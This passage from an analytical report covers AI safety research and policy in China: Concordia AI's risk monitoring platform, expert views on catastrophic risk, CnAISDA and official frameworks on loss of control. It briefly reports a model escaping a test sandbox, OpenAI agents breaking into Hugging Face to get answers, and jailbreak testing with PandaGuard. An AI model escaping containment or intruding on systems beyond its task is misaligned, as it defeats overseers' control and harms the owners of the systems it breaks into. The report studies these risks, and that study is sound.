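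Later counts are much higher. The July 2026 edition, which covers the year to June 2026, counts around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two single months may not show a trend, but April does not seem to have been an outlier. Concordia AI's public database listed 50–60 papers a month by mid-2026, according to the Cognitive Revolution podcast. If the rules for including papers stayed the same, output has roughly quadrupled since early 2024.

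The 2026 edition also lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The rise from 11 is not separate evidence of growth. Even under an unchanged rule, more groups would reach three papers because everyone was publishing more.

These numbers don't measure quality or effect. A paper on making a model forget dangerous knowledge counts once, however many developers adopt the method. Zhou, Ng and Tse tried to assess quality through reputation, and found that eight of the 11 groups had a senior author with a major conference award or nomination, or a place among the most cited 2% in their field. They concluded that the groups' future safety work was likely to be good. These honours were for past work, which may not have been about safety, and they conceded that such measures are incomplete and lag behind events.

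### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI also tests models itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with a report on the third quarter of 2025 and tracked models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

Each model gets two scores in each area. The Capability Score reflects what the model can do, and the Safety Score reflects how well it refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get around its safeguards, or stays honest. The Risk Index combines them, so models with strong abilities and weak safeguards rank as the most worrying. In biology, for example, four models beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, while only 15% of models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful questions.

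The summary of the first report, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, gives these rises in the index over a year:

- 50% for loss of control
- 38% for biological risks
- 31% for cyberattacks
- 17% for chemical risks

These figures are less alarming than they look. Each tracks the highest index reached by any model so far, which can never fall, so one careless developer can push it up while all the others improve. The indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then safer in the three misuse areas, while Grok's index for loss of control rose sharply. An index also has no natural unit, so a 50% rise does not mean a disaster has become 50% more likely.

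Scores on individual tests are easier to interpret. The best result on CyBench, the set of hacking challenges that Shanghai AI Laboratory also used, rose from 25% to 40% in a year. It reached the laboratory's yellow line within months of the July 2025 report.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The difference is plausible, because a developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens and easily check that it does, but no comparable refusal would keep a model under control. Concordia AI's platform also has weaker evidence on loss of control than on misuse. At its launch, the platform relied on honesty as an early-warning sign of loss of control. A model that lies under pressure in a test is still far from one that people cannot shut down, so the stagnation is a reason to worry about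 honesty and only indirectly about control.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 and reported on 12 August that the indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. By then the platform covered 47 models and had added manipulation as a fifth area. Some of the increase is probably real, since leading models became much better at hacking in 2026. But the jump is far larger than the earlier annual rises, and it coincided with the new version. If Concordia AI changed the tests or the formula, only rescoring older models under the new system would show how much of the rise came from the models.

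### Concordia AI's place in the community it describes

Concordia AI has a stake in many of the things it reports on. In the 2024 edition, it judged one committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body, to be the most active on frontier safety. Elsewhere in the report, it disclosed that it was the committee's deputy chief expert. Shanghai AI Laboratory, its partner on the risk framework, co-authored about one in ten of the papers in the 2026 count. Concordia AI's mission also includes promoting international cooperation, and foreigners are more likely to cooperate if they believe China takes safety seriously.

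Much of what Concordia AI publishes about AI safety in China is unflattering. Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that China's top leaders were promoting both AI development and safety "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". After Premier Li Qiang visited AI laboratories in early 2024, the only mention of safety they found in public materials about the visit was on a presentation slide from the Beijing Academy of AI.

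On the risk platform, which Concordia AI publishes in Chinese and English, Chinese models generally have weaker safeguards than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. FAR.AI found the same pattern when it tried to break models' safeguards. According to the Cognitive Revolution podcast, much of the gap between Chinese and American models disappears if those two companies are left out, so the gap reflects their safeguards more than those of American developers in general.

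The public database is the best protection against bias in the paper counts, because anyone can recount the entries under a different rule. The judgements about companies and officials are harder to check, and few organisations in China are able to. Most of the researchers work at universities, and in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, which EconoTimes cites, Nick Corvino described independent safety researchers as having "basically no money". Early public grants were small too. When China's main science foundation invited its first projects on aligning AI with human values, it offered 3 million yuan, about $400,000, and only two of the six research topics concerned safety.

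## Zeng Yi, other Chinese experts and the dispute over catastrophic risk

Zeng Yi (曾毅), who signed the Beijing statement, has worked on the long-term dangers of AI since at least 2019. He is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where he studies brain-inspired AI. In 2019 he helped draft the Beijing AI Principles, which BAAI issued with leading universities and research institutes. The principles mostly cover ordinary matters such as privacy and fairness, but they also call for continuing research into the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

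In May 2023 Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He briefed the UN Security Council two months later. He also sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, has printed a conversation about superintelligence between Zeng and one of its commentators (彭 and 曾, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, 2026).

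### Why Zeng thinks AI could endanger humanity

Zeng told the Security Council that today's AI processes information without understanding it and does not understand what human life and death mean. His near-term fear was that AI would exploit weaknesses that people have not learned to protect. His long-term concern was that nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humanity, and he thought finding one might take decades.

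The long-term argument does not require a hostile machine, but it does need an explanation of why a machine with no reason to protect people would harm them. The usual explanation is that a capable system pursuing almost any goal will seek resources that people also need, and will treat attempts to stop it as obstacles.

In *Redefining Superalignment* (2025), Zeng and his colleagues doubt that people can keep control of a superintelligence by supervision alone, since the supervisors would be weaker than the system. They propose keeping external oversight, with people making the final decisions, and adding a second layer inside the AI. The system would develop a sense of itself and of others, and from that a form of empathy that leads it to work out what people need and to care about it. Humans and AI would then adjust to each other and shape the values of a shared society together.

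Nobody knows how to check whether an AI has empathy or only imitates it, though the proposal is attractive. It is also hard to reconcile with official policy, which aims to keep AI under human control and does not call for people to adapt their values to it.

Like Zeng, Tang Shiqi, dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, thinks that people have to change too. He argues in 唐 (2026), *作答人工智能发展的时代之问*, that AI mirrors human intelligence, so a world of deception, plunder and war will show up in how AI thinks. He expects relations between people and AI to be "complicated and dangerous" until people treat one another humanely. If he is right, safety depends on a moral improvement whose timing nobody can plan, which makes the external oversight in Zeng's plan more important.

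Beijing-AISI, the institute Zeng heads, does more conventional work. Its role in the city of Beijing is roughly that of a national AI safety institute in a country. The institute's *PandaGuard* (2025) tested 19 methods of jailbreaking, or writing prompts that trick a model into answering a harmful request, against 49 models. It also tested 12 defences and used several automated judges to decide whether each attack had worked. No defence was best on every measure. The judges disagreed often enough to affect the results, so a model's safety score depends partly on which judge is used. The study is useful evidence about misuse, but it does not test Zeng's larger claim about superintelligence.

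### Present danger, distant danger or none

Zheng Nanning, an AI scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, also treats catastrophe as a present concern and has warned about AI that improves itself. In October 2025, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed an international call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The proposed ban goes further than the Beijing red lines, which would let developers build very capable systems within those limits.

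The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, treats loss of control of AI as a severe risk but a medium-to-low priority. *AI Safety in China #24* summarises CAICT's 58-page report from November 2025, which ranked risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. Loss of control scored "very high" on severity but low on the other two criteria. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher overall.

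CAICT's method partly counts the technology's immaturity twice, since that is largely why loss of control is unlikely soon. Ranking risks by near-term likelihood also suits problems that regulators can fix once they appear, and loss of control may not be one of them. CAICT did ask for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

Its testing has followed its priorities. Ding points out in *ChinAI #343* that CAICT's safety benchmark of April 2024 covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", while the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. The industry ministry's sector does plenty of safety work, but much of it addresses problems like hallucination. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (July 2026) describes a new state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and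 hallucinations.

Eric Xu of Huawei offered a different reason for calm in September 2026, when he said that Chinese models may not yet be capable enough to show the dangers that worry Americans. There was already some evidence against this. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox (a closed test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A sandbox escape is far from a catastrophe, but it is the sort of behaviour that Xu thought Chinese models might be too weak to show. Even if he was right at the time, his argument will no longer apply once the models improve.

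Some writers reject the premise. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in a Party periodical, 杨 (2026) argues that AI is a tool of production with no independent consciousness, values or moral responsibility. He attributes the panic about machines replacing people to ignorance of the technology. Six weeks later, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, undercut this reassurance. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, 钟 (2026) compared the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that July to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. The agents were only trying to finish the task, so an AI can be a tool without a will of its own and still do something nobody wanted.

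Many people also believe that the Chinese state could simply stop a rogue system. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo describes the likely response in Beijing as pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. China could probably shut down a data centre faster than most democracies could, but officials would first have to notice that something was wrong, and they could not recall an open-weight model that people had downloaded abroad.

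Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that the State Council, China's cabinet, needs explicit authority to suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He also admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law at all.

It is hard to say how many experts hold each of these views. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quietness of the Chinese debate to "control, not consent". If so, silence is poor evidence of agreement. The lack of open debate may also weaken the arguments people do make. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent scientists, finds their concerns broadly reasonable but sometimes vague on details, as if nobody had challenged them much.

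### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a worldwide "pacing of the frontier" and said that it would need China's cooperation. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and that state media called it a "Cold War playbook". An analyst at the research group Omdia told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

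The suspicion has some basis, because the strongest models are American and a freeze at the current frontier would tend to preserve the American lead. But President Trump opposed restraint on the ground that it would only benefit China. A slowdown can't favor each country over the other, and its effect on each would depend on terms that nobody had negotiated. A proposer's motive also has little bearing on whether the danger is real.

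That same month, the state-run *Global Times*, which attacked Amodei's plan, also relayed a warning from three Anthropic researchers that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. The newspaper's objection to the plan was mainly to Americans setting the pace.

Some Chinese experts support stopping AI work in an emergency. In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. They proposed international emergency plans that would include suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. They wanted the UN to have a central role, partly because only a few countries take part in joint testing of frontier models. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, the security centre Fu Ying leads, also presents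 AI's cross-border dangers as a reason for China and the United States to talk.

The two governments have since moved a little in that direction. At their September summit they agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. After another meeting in November, Trump said he and Xi Jinping would do "some joint guardrails". The Chinese record of that meeting contained little further detail.

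### Loss of control in official documents

| Date | Document | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Framework, expanded version | Adds a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and a principle of "preventing loss of control" |
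| September 2026 | Framework, latest version | Recognises loss of control, and the biological risks of AI |
| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi* | In an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival |

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the work on the frameworks. They are not laws, but they show what its experts think regulators should prepare for. The *Qiushi* article matters because the journal sets out the Party leadership's position on theory. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

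The language has clearly become stronger since the experts began their warnings, but it is much harder to show that the warnings caused the change.

The September 2024 framework came six months after the Beijing meeting and shares two of its concerns, self-replication and the pursuit of power. But a national standards committee had already listed self-replication and deception in February 2024, a month before the meeting, and Premier Li Qiang had spoken of red lines in AI that January. The Oxford statement had already called for red lines in October 2023, so the scientists could have influenced Li, but no public evidence shows that he took the phrase from them.

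The 2024 scenario also suggests that its drafters had other sources. They worried that AI might become self-aware, which is one of CAICT's categories of frontier risk but not one of the five Beijing red lines. They may also have drawn on foreign writing. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* traces how Chinese online media summarised four well-known Western essays on superintelligence, often conveying urgency while avoiding topics such as Party control.

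Officials may also influence experts. An expert commentary on the regulator's website described the 2025 principle as a guard against losses of control that threaten "human survival and development". The report that Zeng co-led for the World Internet Conference uses nearly the same words. Experts who want officials to listen have good reason to use the government's vocabulary, so shared phrases are weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

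The best case for the experts' influence on policy rests on the posts they hold and the meetings they attend. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that published China's ethical norms for AI in 2021, which included a call to keep AI always under human control. Xi used almost the same wording in July 2026, although the State Council's AI plan had already called for AI to be "controllable" in 2017. Zhou Bowen has a similar opportunity for influence through his standards group. Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, at its study session on AI in April 2025. The official account of that session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but it did not report what Zheng had told the leaders.

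### CnAISDA

The experts' clearest achievement is an institution. After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In July the Party's Central Committee adopted the goal of creating an AI safety supervision system, but did not specify which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up rival bodies, some of which presented themselves on their websites as the Chinese institute.

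The government avoided choosing between them. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China on AI safety, debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. One of these members ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

The network is centred on Tsinghua and uses the university's address and telephone number. Singer and colleagues identify Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng as notable figures in building it. Fu championed it publicly, although the association's website did not mention her. She said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship to the government.

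In mid-2025, CnAISDA had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it did not test models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes its resources as limited. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's main job was to speak for China abroad, and its website was only in English.

CnAISDA's texts are also slightly bolder in English. In the English version of its launch document, it proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version refers only to giving early warning about such systems, without thresholds. The English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in the Chinese name.

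### Policy entrepreneurs without much authority

Singer and colleagues call the people behind CnAISDA "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their expertise and connections to move an idea onto the government's agenda. In this account, they took a concern from international science, adapted it to Chinese politics, and won official backing for it. But Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another American think tank, writes that the community "appears to wield far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies".

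Lee's main evidence is the priorities of powerful officials. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security, including the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. He wanted stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology, not slower development. The economic ministries are carrying out a plan to raise the adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee sees the Chinese debate as one between control and speed, and argues that the term "human control" does not specify who would have control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

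The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Singer and colleagues also call the experts' position a minority one, and think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, had already found that safety was rising on Beijing's agenda but remained tied to geopolitical competition. The experts can apparently help get a danger mentioned in an official document, but there is little sign that they can make a ministry spend money on it or stop a company from releasing a model.

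Rules would be stronger evidence of the scientists' influence than speeches. In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines on AI agents that require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say that users should keep the final decision. These provisions are close to what the scientists have asked for, but a regulator worried only about agents deleting files or leaking data might have written much the same thing.

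Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have also signed safety commitments under the AI Industry Alliance of China. Lee argues that their most pressing worry is still politically sensitive output, which can put them out of business long before any catastrophe does. By November 2026 Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That could cross the red line on autonomous improvement, and no Chinese regulator is known to require Zhipu to show that it would not.
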